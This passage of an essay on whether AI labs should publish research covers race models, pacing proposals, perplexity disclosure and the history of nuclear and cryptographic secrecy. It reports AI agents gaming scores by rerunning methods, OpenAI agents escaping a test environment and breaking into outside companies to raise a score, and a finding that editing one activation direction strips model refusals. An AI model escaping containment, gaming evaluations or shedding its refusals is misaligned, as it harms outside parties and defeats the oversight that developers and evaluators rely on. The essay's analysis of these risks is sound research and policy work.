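Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't spill over too much into other kinds of openness. Learning from human feedback shows how large the spillover can be. This method trains a model to produce the outputs people choose when they compare two. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach simulated robots and game-playing agents tasks whose goals are hard to write down. They hoped it would help people communicate complicated goals to AI systems, which is an important part of making those systems safe.

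In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 and found that people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original model, which had 175 billion. The method made the model better at following instructions and much more useful. OpenAI then used the method in ChatGPT. According to Wasil and colleagues, ChatGPT's release appears to have increased hype and sped up AI progress.

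Christiano defended the work in a 2023 essay. He argued that safety researchers needed to get past this basic method before they could study harder problems, and that companies could have got much of the commercial benefit from simpler methods, such as training on examples of good answers. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, capability researchers would have had something nearly as good anyway. That is plausible, but nobody can check what would have happened in 2022 without the method.

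The example supports Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to assess both a paper and the later methods it might lead to. Someone who judged the 2017 work by its simulated robots would have seen little commercial value in it. But researchers who took the advice too far would publish nothing, since almost any idea in machine learning might lead to something powerful.

Researchers also disagree about publishing work on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Supporters of publication say this work might let people catch a deceptive model, and that a small field needs outsiders to read and extend its research. Opponents worry that understanding models makes it easier to build better ones, and there is some evidence for this. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a model that help it continue patterns from earlier in a text. The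 same year, a Stanford-led group used a test based on this finding to design an alternative to the standard architecture of language models.

Another finding has helped attackers and defenders more directly. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction in its internal activity. Anyone with a model's weights can use this to remove its refusals, so publishing the finding made open-weight models easier to misuse. But it also gave their developers a tool for protecting them. The AI agents in Chen and colleagues' study combined edits to the same direction with safety training to make models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

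Some alignment researchers argue that safety and capability work are often inseparable. Making a system do what people intend usually makes it more useful, and a researcher can't align a system without knowing a lot about how it works. Research that identifies a risk can also show developers how to improve performance. Anthropic's list of safety research includes a study that found teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. A safety researcher might take this as a reason to be careful with teams, but a developer in a hurry might start using them because they are more effective.

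A team can study safety and capability together and still publish its tests without its training recipe, so laboratories don't have to publish all such work or none of it. Safety and capability are hardest to separate when the safety method is itself the capability gain, as with human feedback. They are much easier to separate in a set of test questions, although developers can train towards those too.

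### Automated safety research at Anthropic

Chen and colleagues' August 2026 study is a good test of all this because it comes from a laboratory that keeps its models closed but gives away a fairly powerful research tool. Anthropic's blog gives the study a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. That title omits the qualifier "well-characterized", which matters because the study covers only ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks.

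For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model. Each method got about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents could see their scores but not the test questions, and they couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model. A separate program rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the top method also improved on the original model in a test the agents had never seen.

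The study also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the humans. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

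The team released its code and benchmarks, so outsiders with paid access to Claude can repeat much of the work. At about $4 an hour for each agent, running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of graphics processors and automatic checks. A university group or a small company that makes open-weight models can afford that. These groups are in the Goldilocks zone, since the largest laboratories could probably build something similar themselves.

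Anthropic did not release the weights of the Claude agents, or the early version of Opus 4.8 that the team used in its last experiment. In that experiment, the slightly weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours making training data to correct the early version. Its best attempt used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Meta used over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, though the 2,400 examples addressed only the ten failures. This experiment is probably the most relevant to AGI, because laboratories may have to use current models to align stronger ones, but outsiders can't repeat it.

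A malicious user could try to use the released system to search for training methods that make a model more deceptive or compliant. That seems to add little danger, since people can already strip the safety training from open-weight models. Careless developers may be a bigger problem. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, so that developers wrongly believe they have made a model safe. Chen and colleagues limit this danger by using measurable failures, and say their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. A developer who ignores that caveat might launch a dangerous system because it passed ten tests.

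The released code might also speed up capability work. It automates a search for training methods that raise a score, and a developer could presumably replace the safety tests with tests of mathematics or programming. Cheaper safety training would also let a company release its next model sooner. Anthropic could have reduced the first risk by publishing the finished methods and benchmarks without the code that runs the search. But the team caught its agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, for example by rerunning an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Without the code, outsiders would have found it much harder to check for cheating that the team had missed.

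## Judging how publication changes the race between developers

Publication can make every developer less careful, including the one that published, because it can help rivals catch up, and a laboratory may give up its plans for careful testing when a rival is close behind.

### How sharing tightens the race

Bostrom set out this argument in a 2016 report and again in the 2017 article. Developers differ in their ideas, computing power and data. When they all have the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more groups can build systems close to the best. For example, a laboratory with a secret training method that needs only a quarter of the usual computing power can do as much training as a rival with four times as many chips. If it publishes the method, it loses this advantage once the rival gets the method working.

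A leader in a tight race may be unable to pause. Bostrom imagines that designing, building and testing the controls takes six months after the rest of the AI works. A laboratory with a twelve-month lead can do that work and still finish first. If its lead is only two months, a rival that skips the work will launch an uncontrolled system four months before the careful laboratory is ready.

The number of rivals matters as well as how close they are, because a large enough group probably includes someone willing to go ahead without safeguards. If each rival independently had a 10% chance of being willing, the chance of at least one such rival would be 27% in a group of three and 65% in a group of ten. A larger group would also find it harder to agree to stop.

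The same pressure applies to any safety measure that makes a system perform worse. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead could accept the slower system for a while and use the time to find a better method or get an agreement that nobody will launch the unsafe kind. If rivals were just behind, the developer could lose its lead by accepting the slower system.

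All this concerns the final stage of the race. If AGI is far off, ideas published today will have spread widely by that stage anyway, so Bostrom thinks a project might publish early and close up later. He also notes that a laboratory free to stop sharing hasn't really promised anyone a share of advanced AI. The argument for publishing early work is harder to make in late 2026, when the heads of leading laboratories say that AI is already speeding up its own development.

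Openness could also make the race less intense. Developers who expect to share the benefits even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety. But publishing a training method doesn't entitle anyone to a share of the profits from AGI. Bostrom suggests that rivals share the benefits by owning stock in one another, running joint research ventures or pledging to collaborate.

### Who would hold power afterwards

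Bostrom separates the control problem, which is getting an AI to do what its designers intend, from the political problem of getting whoever holds such an AI to use it for the common good. A tighter race seems bad for control, but its political effects are more mixed.

Openness is attractive mainly because it makes a small group less likely to capture the future, since no developer would be far enough ahead to keep the benefits to itself. But openness also lowers the chance of what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world with a single top-level decision-making body able to solve global coordination problems. A singleton could be a dictatorship or a federation in which everyone votes, so someone could consistently fear capture by a small group and still hope for a singleton.

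Such a body might be necessary if some future technology gives attackers a large advantage over defenders. If a destructive microorganism were cheap to engineer but very expensive to protect against, somebody in a world with many independent powers would probably release one eventually, perhaps by accident. Bostrom also worries that competing owners might copy digital workers until each one earned barely enough to cover its electricity and hardware. Any country that passed laws to protect these workers' welfare could lose the business to another.

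If hardware is scarce, publishing algorithms helps governments and large companies that are already powerful. Computing power matters more when the algorithms are public, and governments and wealthy firms can buy or control it much more easily than they can arrange a scientific breakthrough.

If hardware is plentiful and only an idea is missing, openness can help small groups instead. If a group's chance of making each discovery is proportional to its size, a group of 10 that has to make two discoveries alone has about a hundredth of the chance of a group of 100. If others have published the first discovery, the small group needs only the second, and has a tenth of the larger group's chance. So the same policy might strengthen a government or an unknown start-up, depending on whether hardware or ideas limit progress.

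Bostrom judges that closer competition has a negative political effect overall for someone trying to minimise existential risk. This judgement depends on his view that failing to coordinate is more dangerous than being ruled by whoever wins. A reader who thinks permanent tyranny by one company is the more likely disaster can accept the rest of his analysis and still favour openness.

### A model of the race

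Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned the argument about safety into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, but thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

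In one example, two teams know each other's capabilities, with the leader at 1.2, the follower at 0.9 and enmity at 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, it scores 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The follower can beat that with any safety level below 0.5, and a level just below 0.5 gives it an expected payoff of almost 0.5. Letting the leader win would give it only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the follower cuts its safety and wins.

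The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.6. Now the follower gets 0.3 by losing, and can win only with a safety level below 0.3, so it has no reason to try to win. The leader wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. In general, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader publishes a result that halves its lead from 0.3 to 0.15, its safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

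Both teams in this example would prefer a safe system and know exactly how dangerous their own is. The leader still takes a 40% risk because it would lose the race if it were any more careful.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that extra information also increases it. The table gives the average risks for *n* teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 5 teams |
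|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | *μ* / (*ne*) | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | *c* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*e*) | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | lead / *e* | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, can't tell whether a small cut in safety would win it the race. If it has only one rival, the cut isn't worth the danger. Once the teams can see that their capabilities are close, each knows how much it would have to cut safety to win.

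Publication can change several parts of this model at once. A published method may bring new teams into the race. It also makes the existing teams more alike, which amounts to lowering *μ*. With two teams that know everyone's capability and *e* = 1, lowering *μ* from 2 to 1 raises the risk from 42% to 67%. If openness made the teams trust each other more, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 while *μ* stayed at 2, the risk would drop from 42% to 23%. The model can't predict which of these effects a particular paper would have.

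Even in this model, adding a team can lower the risk when enmity is very low and each team knows only its own capability. The best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, and it can trade some of that extra capability for safety. With *e* = 0.1 and *μ* = 1, adding a third team lowers the risk from 39.4% to 37.5%.

### Races that don't have to happen

The model makes the strong assumptions that each team chooses once, that nobody can make an agreement, and that everyone knows the true risk. A team that underestimated the danger would cut its safety further without realising it. The precise percentages therefore mean little outside the model, although the mechanism behind them seems sound.

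In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues studied how safe and unsafe behaviour spreads among competing developers. When a developer can win the race soon, those who ignore safety tend to win, which harms society. Regulation helps only under some conditions, because in a long race the progress lost to caution can outweigh the accidents it prevents, and society may do better if developers take more risks. A rule against publishing could therefore be sensible near the end of the race but harmful decades earlier, which fits Bostrom's point about timing.

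Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, have also asked whether the players would race at all. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes their two-player model, which has four parameters: the capability gap, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether the prize exists. If that harm would outweigh the benefit of winning, a player may prefer to stop.

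The model has four possible outcomes, depending on these values: both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. The researchers call the fourth outcome Subversion. According to The New Indian Express, Subversion ends in the model when the laggard comes to believe that a catastrophe would do it more harm, but not when its supply of chips is cut.

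If that is right, publishing convincing evidence of danger could slow a laggard more than withholding a method would. But a laggard won't slow down if it thinks the evidence is a trick to keep it behind, so it has to be able to check the evidence itself.

### Can many AIs keep one another in check?

Some people want a close race. When Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, he argued that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". If everyone has powerful AI, no person or small group can use it to dominate the rest. The same argument applies to accidents, because other AIs could contain one that escaped its developer's control.

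Companies, courts, newspapers and armies keep one another in check in this way, and few people would feel safer if one organisation ran them all. Developers who favour caution accept part of the argument too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones.

Bostrom replies that the AIs may all have the same flaw. Open development makes this more likely, because laboratories can copy one another's code and algorithms instead of inventing their own. If ten AIs each had an independent 10% chance of turning against their operators, the chance that all ten did so would be one in ten billion. If they inherited one flaw from a shared design, that chance could be as high as 10%.

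Even AIs with different flaws might not protect people. Bostrom points out that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species of their time. Systems can also fail because of how they interact, as simple trading programs did in the 2010 stock market "flash crash". Companies mostly compete peacefully because a state enforces the law, but a state might be unable to enforce it against AIs stronger than itself.

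An incident in July 2026 gives this reply some support. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to raise their score on a test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes the agents as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. The agents didn't keep one another in check, but they all came from one developer, so the incident is weak evidence of how rival companies' AIs would treat each other. It is a better argument against relying on many copies or near-copies of one model, which could happen if everyone built on the same release.

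### Asking rivals to slow down

That incident was one of two reasons Amodei gave in September for slowing down. The other was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. He wanted developers to take enough time to make their models safe, and he wanted outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He didn't ask developers to stop training models.

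He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The first step is the only one a company can take alone without falling behind, as the theory would predict. Axios called the laboratories' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off slowing down but each is tempted to keep going.

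Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He says researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom has a similar worry, that developers can do some of the control work only once they have an advanced system. If both are right, a month of lead is worth much more now than in 2023, and so is any secret that protects that lead.

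Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk also endorsed it, but he expected research to continue and thought companies might instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from their misuse but do little to slow the race, since each company would still have to worry about what its rivals were training in private.

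Governments were less keen. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. In the Leuven model, a belief that the winner takes everything narrows the range of agreements that both sides would rationally accept.

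American antitrust law, which is meant to stop competitors colluding, may hinder companies that want to cooperate. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warns that fear of antitrust action could deter laboratories from testing models together or sharing information. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), he adds that the law might prevent them from agreeing to pause. The New Indian Express reports that Amodei wants an exemption.

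Critics distrust the proposal partly because it comes from Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the current race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic is winning it, and asks whether the industry should police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would benefit established companies and stifle new ones. A limit that preserved Anthropic's lead would benefit Anthropic, so its support is weak evidence that the limit is wise. Support from companies that trail Anthropic is better evidence, though they are all established too.

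Amodei returned to the subject in November and proposed legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves. He also defended Anthropic's original strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top". The company would publish safety methods that others could adopt, and attract good staff by behaving responsibly, so that competitors would have to match it. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but this is the company's own assessment.

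### OpenAI publishes a score

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed years of internal measurements of how well the company's models predict text in his essay, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures are useful to rivals, but he hoped that sharing them would make an agreement easier. Laboratories usually treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

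The measure applies to pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token, or fragment of text, in a huge collection of documents. OpenAI tests the model on a sample of its own computer code that it kept out of the training data. A lower log-perplexity means better predictions. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, they convert into the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model gives to the token that comes next.

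| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reports or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Next range | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | New capabilities that nobody can yet name |

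Pachocki admits that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. He thinks AI could produce an avalanche of improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that safety work could keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to current monitoring of models' written reasoning.

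OpenAI's chief scientist leaves out most of what a treaty would need. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he gave no first limit and no date. The International Business Times's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal also doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

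OpenAI acknowledges that perplexity has a serious gap as a measure of intelligence. Training a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score about the same. A limit based only on perplexity would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. If developers agreed to such a limit now, they could put more effort into other kinds of training.

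thezvi reports that a rival, Microsoft, soon followed OpenAI's example. With permission, Microsoft used OpenAI's test data and published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which it described as close to the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' scores are comparable because they split text into tokens in the same way. Most laboratories can't publish comparable scores because they use different tokens and lack OpenAI's data. thezvi wanted Anthropic to publish too, but thought securities law might make that risky before mid-December because the company had just sold shares to the public.

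### When disclosure calms a race

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, information about capabilities raises the average risk, but the effect differs greatly between close races and others. The average alone is therefore not enough to condemn OpenAI's disclosure.

In the two-team case from the first table, with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, a leader with a capability of 1.8 chooses a safety level of 0.9 if each team knows only its own capability. That leaves a 10% chance of disaster. If both teams publish their capabilities and the follower is at 0.3, the leader sees that its lead of 1.5 is large enough to choose full safety, and the risk falls to zero. If the follower is at 1.6, the lead is only 0.2, so the leader lowers its safety level to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

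Publishing capabilities therefore slows a race when it shows the leader is further ahead than it feared, and speeds the race up when it shows the teams are closer than they thought. Outsiders can't easily tell which applied in November 2026. Microsoft's score put it behind OpenAI's best models on this measure, but Anthropic, which Alberto names with OpenAI as the two companies dominating the frontier, had published nothing comparable.

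Disclosure can also make an agreement possible, although the model excludes agreements. A laboratory can't promise to stop at a certain score if nobody else knows how to measure it. In the two-team case, letting everyone see everyone's capability raises the average risk from 33% to 42%. If an agreement would cut the risk to 10%, a figure invented for illustration, disclosure lowers the average risk as long as the chance of agreement is above about 26%. Two companies that both say they want a limit could easily have that chance of agreeing, but it would be hard to reach if the Chinese and American governments also had to agree.

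An agreement also has to hold when developers are tempted to cheat. The New Indian Express compares pacing with the nuclear test ban of 1963, which covered tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but not underground, because other countries couldn't detect underground tests from a distance. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, so Amodei's first step would make Pachocki's limit much more credible. Without evaluators, a laboratory could publish a flattering score for an old model while training a better one, and the honest laboratories would have given their rivals information and received nothing in return.

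A laboratory's statements about its score also affect the race. OpenAI disclosed no training recipe, but Pachocki told competitors that a score of 0.76 is achievable and that remarkable mathematics followed, which makes the prize look bigger. He also warned that existing safety audits should become less reliable in the next range of scores, which makes losing control look more likely. In the Leuven model, the first message encourages racing and the second encourages a pause, so a competitor that believes only the first will buy more chips.

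## Estimating how long a withheld result stays secret

A laboratory that keeps a training method secret gains time only until its rivals get the method. They might discover it themselves, hire someone who knows it, or steal it. If the laboratory sells a product that uses the method, rivals can study the product for clues. They can also train their own models on its outputs and get much of the benefit without learning the method. If the laboratory suddenly stops publishing, rivals may suspect that it has found something.

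These risks add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that each month there is a 5% chance that a rival rediscovers the method, a 3% chance that a departing employee passes it on and a 2% chance that somebody steals it. The chance that it stays secret all month is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 90%, so it has an even chance of staying secret for 6.8 months. Preventing every theft would raise that only to 8.5 months, because the other two risks would remain.

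Each additional trusted recipient makes a leak more likely. If each has a 1% chance per month of letting the result reach an irresponsible group, the chance of a leak within six months is 26% with 5 recipients and 95% with 50. In the earlier worked example, selective sharing stopped being better than withholding when the chance of a leak reached 25%, which is slightly below the risk with even 5 recipients.

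### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

The commenter who favoured control in the 2010 thread cited the limits that the great military powers placed on technical knowledge during and after the Second World War. Nuclear fission is the obvious test case, and physicists tried to keep it secret before most governments did.

Historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) uses participants' papers and interviews to reconstruct physicists' attempt to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had wondered since 1933 whether such a reaction could release enormous amounts of energy. By 1935 he wanted to share dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries, which amounts to selective dissemination. Leading British physicists thought his reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the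 versions he was then considering. Szilard complained that people would keep thinking it was too early to act until it was too late.

In December 1938 scientists found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough new neutrons to split other nuclei. Szilard, now in New York, asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep work on this question secret, but Fermi dismissed the request.

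On 2 February 1939 Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a group in Paris. In his recollections, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he told Joliot-Curie that nobody should publish if uranium turned out to release neutrons. In Weart's summary of the letter, Szilard was more tentative, writing that secrecy might be needed and that he would cable if physicists agreed on it. No cable came for weeks, and in March the Paris group published its finding that uranium does release neutrons.

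Fermi's and Szilard's groups at Columbia had found the same thing independently at almost the same time. According to Weart, Paris and Columbia were the only places doing this kind of experiment, though both Fermi and the French believed that physicists everywhere were working on the question. A researcher who publishes because "someone else will do it next month" may also be overestimating how many others are working on the problem.

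Szilard and his friends then came close to an agreement. They proposed that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but delay printing and circulate manuscripts among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority. Niels Bohr doubted it would work but went along with it. Prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support.

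Joliot-Curie refused in early April. He believed in openness between scientists and thought a bomb was a long way off. He also needed credit for discoveries to get money for research on nuclear power. The French doubted that everybody would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially since they had heard of it only from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics community. They had also seen a mistaken news report that Americans had already announced the same result. Weart thinks they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

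On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and Weart thinks the news may have had a similar effect in the Soviet Union. Withholding the number would probably have delayed these countries' nuclear programmes, but it is much less likely that it would have prevented them because, as *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, 1986) points out, it was already common knowledge that a bomb had come closer.

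### The restraint that worked

American physicists tried again in 1940, when war had made secrecy easier to justify. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the measurement secret after George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, asked him to.

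Later that year German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, so they turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart says that publishing the American figure might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. This is the best evidence that withholding one result held back a dangerous rival, but it still relies on a guess about what German scientists would have done with the number. The secrecy also hurt friendly scientists, because the British and French thought carbon an unlikely choice too, and the American measurement could have corrected them.

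In June 1940 the journal *Physical Review* published an experiment showing the first step towards making plutonium. The experimenters hadn't noticed the connection with fission. Louis Turner of Princeton had just agreed to withhold a paper that predicted the remaining steps, a paper that Weart calls a prescription for the easiest route to a bomb.

Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee released harmless papers and circulated the others to a limited number of researchers. He expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

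Szilard's first secrecy campaign collapsed in about two months, while Breit's scheme lasted until the government took over. The war helped Breit, as did the fact that nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office. AI researchers can post their own papers online in an afternoon, so a similar scheme would instead need the agreement of a few large employers. That might be easier to get now that those employers have commercial reasons for secrecy.

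### What the Soviet Union learned

Breit's success may have alerted the Soviet Union to the secret research. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biographical article, describes how the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one.

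The gap in the journals probably revealed less than this story suggests. Flyorov wrote in 1942, but according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, Soviet intelligence had discovered the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. The physicist V. A. Maslov had urged military use of atomic energy even earlier, in his *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), citing recent research that was mostly published abroad. Soviet leaders therefore had information from spies and published papers as well as the gap. The gap also showed Flyorov only that there was a secret, not how to build a reactor.

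The risk of exposure is greatest when people can see exactly what is missing. Restricted Data, a blog on the history of nuclear secrecy, describes how American officials tried to hide a detail of the Hanford reactors and drew attention to it when people noticed the attempt. A laboratory can reduce this risk by withholding results routinely, so that no single missing paper stands out. Frontier AI companies now publish so little about training that a rival would learn little from one more omission.

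Espionage supplied much more detail. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed in January 1950 to giving the Soviet Union a great deal of information about American weapons. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. It is hard to tell how long the Soviet Union would have taken without spies. Holloway describes a bitter dispute in Russia over how much credit its scientists and its intelligence services each deserve in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996).

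The evidence on the hydrogen bomb is better, because Holloway could draw on a study of Soviet archives by German Goncharov, a physicist in the weapons programme. Intelligence about American work first prompted Soviet interest in such a weapon. But the early American designs that Fuchs described didn't work, and Soviet scientists kept trying to develop one of them until early 1954. Fuchs also passed on the idea of radiation implosion, which became central to the successful American design of 1951, but nobody on either side understood its importance at the time. The Soviet programme arrived at an equivalent design about three years after the American one.

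Someone who steals an AI laboratory's notes may not be able to tell its discoveries from its mistakes, because the notes presumably include many promising ideas that failed at larger scale. A thief who also learned which ideas the laboratory used in its final system would save far more time.

### Public-key cryptography

In ordinary cryptography, the sender and recipient need to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography in secret, and academics later rediscovered it independently.

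| Discovery | Secretly at GCHQ | Publicly | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general idea | James Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| A practical encryption method, now called RSA | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| A way to agree on a key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

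GCHQ didn't disclose any of this until 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. There is good evidence that GCHQ got there first, although a claim made twenty years later deserves some suspicion. GCHQ released the original papers, Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* reports that experts consider the claims valid, and Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted them too.

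GCHQ's staff kept the idea secret for 27 years, but outsiders discovered it independently after six. Better security couldn't have delayed them, because they had never seen GCHQ's work.

Rediscovery took years in cryptography but at most weeks for the neutrons released by uranium fission. The difference seems to be due to what was already public. The discovery of fission had just given every nuclear physicist the same obvious next question, whereas few people outside the intelligence agencies worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, and most of them would have found the idea of publishing a key absurd. A researcher estimating how long her own result will stay secret could ask how many groups are working on the same problem and whether a recent publication points straight at the answer. On both counts, AI in 2026 looks more like nuclear physics in 1939 than cryptography in the early 1970s.

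These cases could still make secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because historians can study only the secrets that came out.

### From GPT-3 to DeepSeek-R1

After OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019, a group of AI researchers met to practise making such decisions. In *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley reported that refusing to publish might delay similar work by only "a few months or years". They suggested asking what people could do to prepare during the delay. Several participants thought news leaks could force a laboratory to decide before it was ready.

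GPT-3, OpenAI's next large language model, took one to two years to match. OpenAI described it in May 2020 without releasing its weights. AI21 Labs offered access to a model of about the same size in August 2021, 15 months later, and Meta let researchers download one in May 2022, after 24 months. But OpenAI's paper had explained the basic method, so most of this delay can't have been due to secrecy. Other groups also needed money, chips, engineers and a reason to think the expense was worthwhile.

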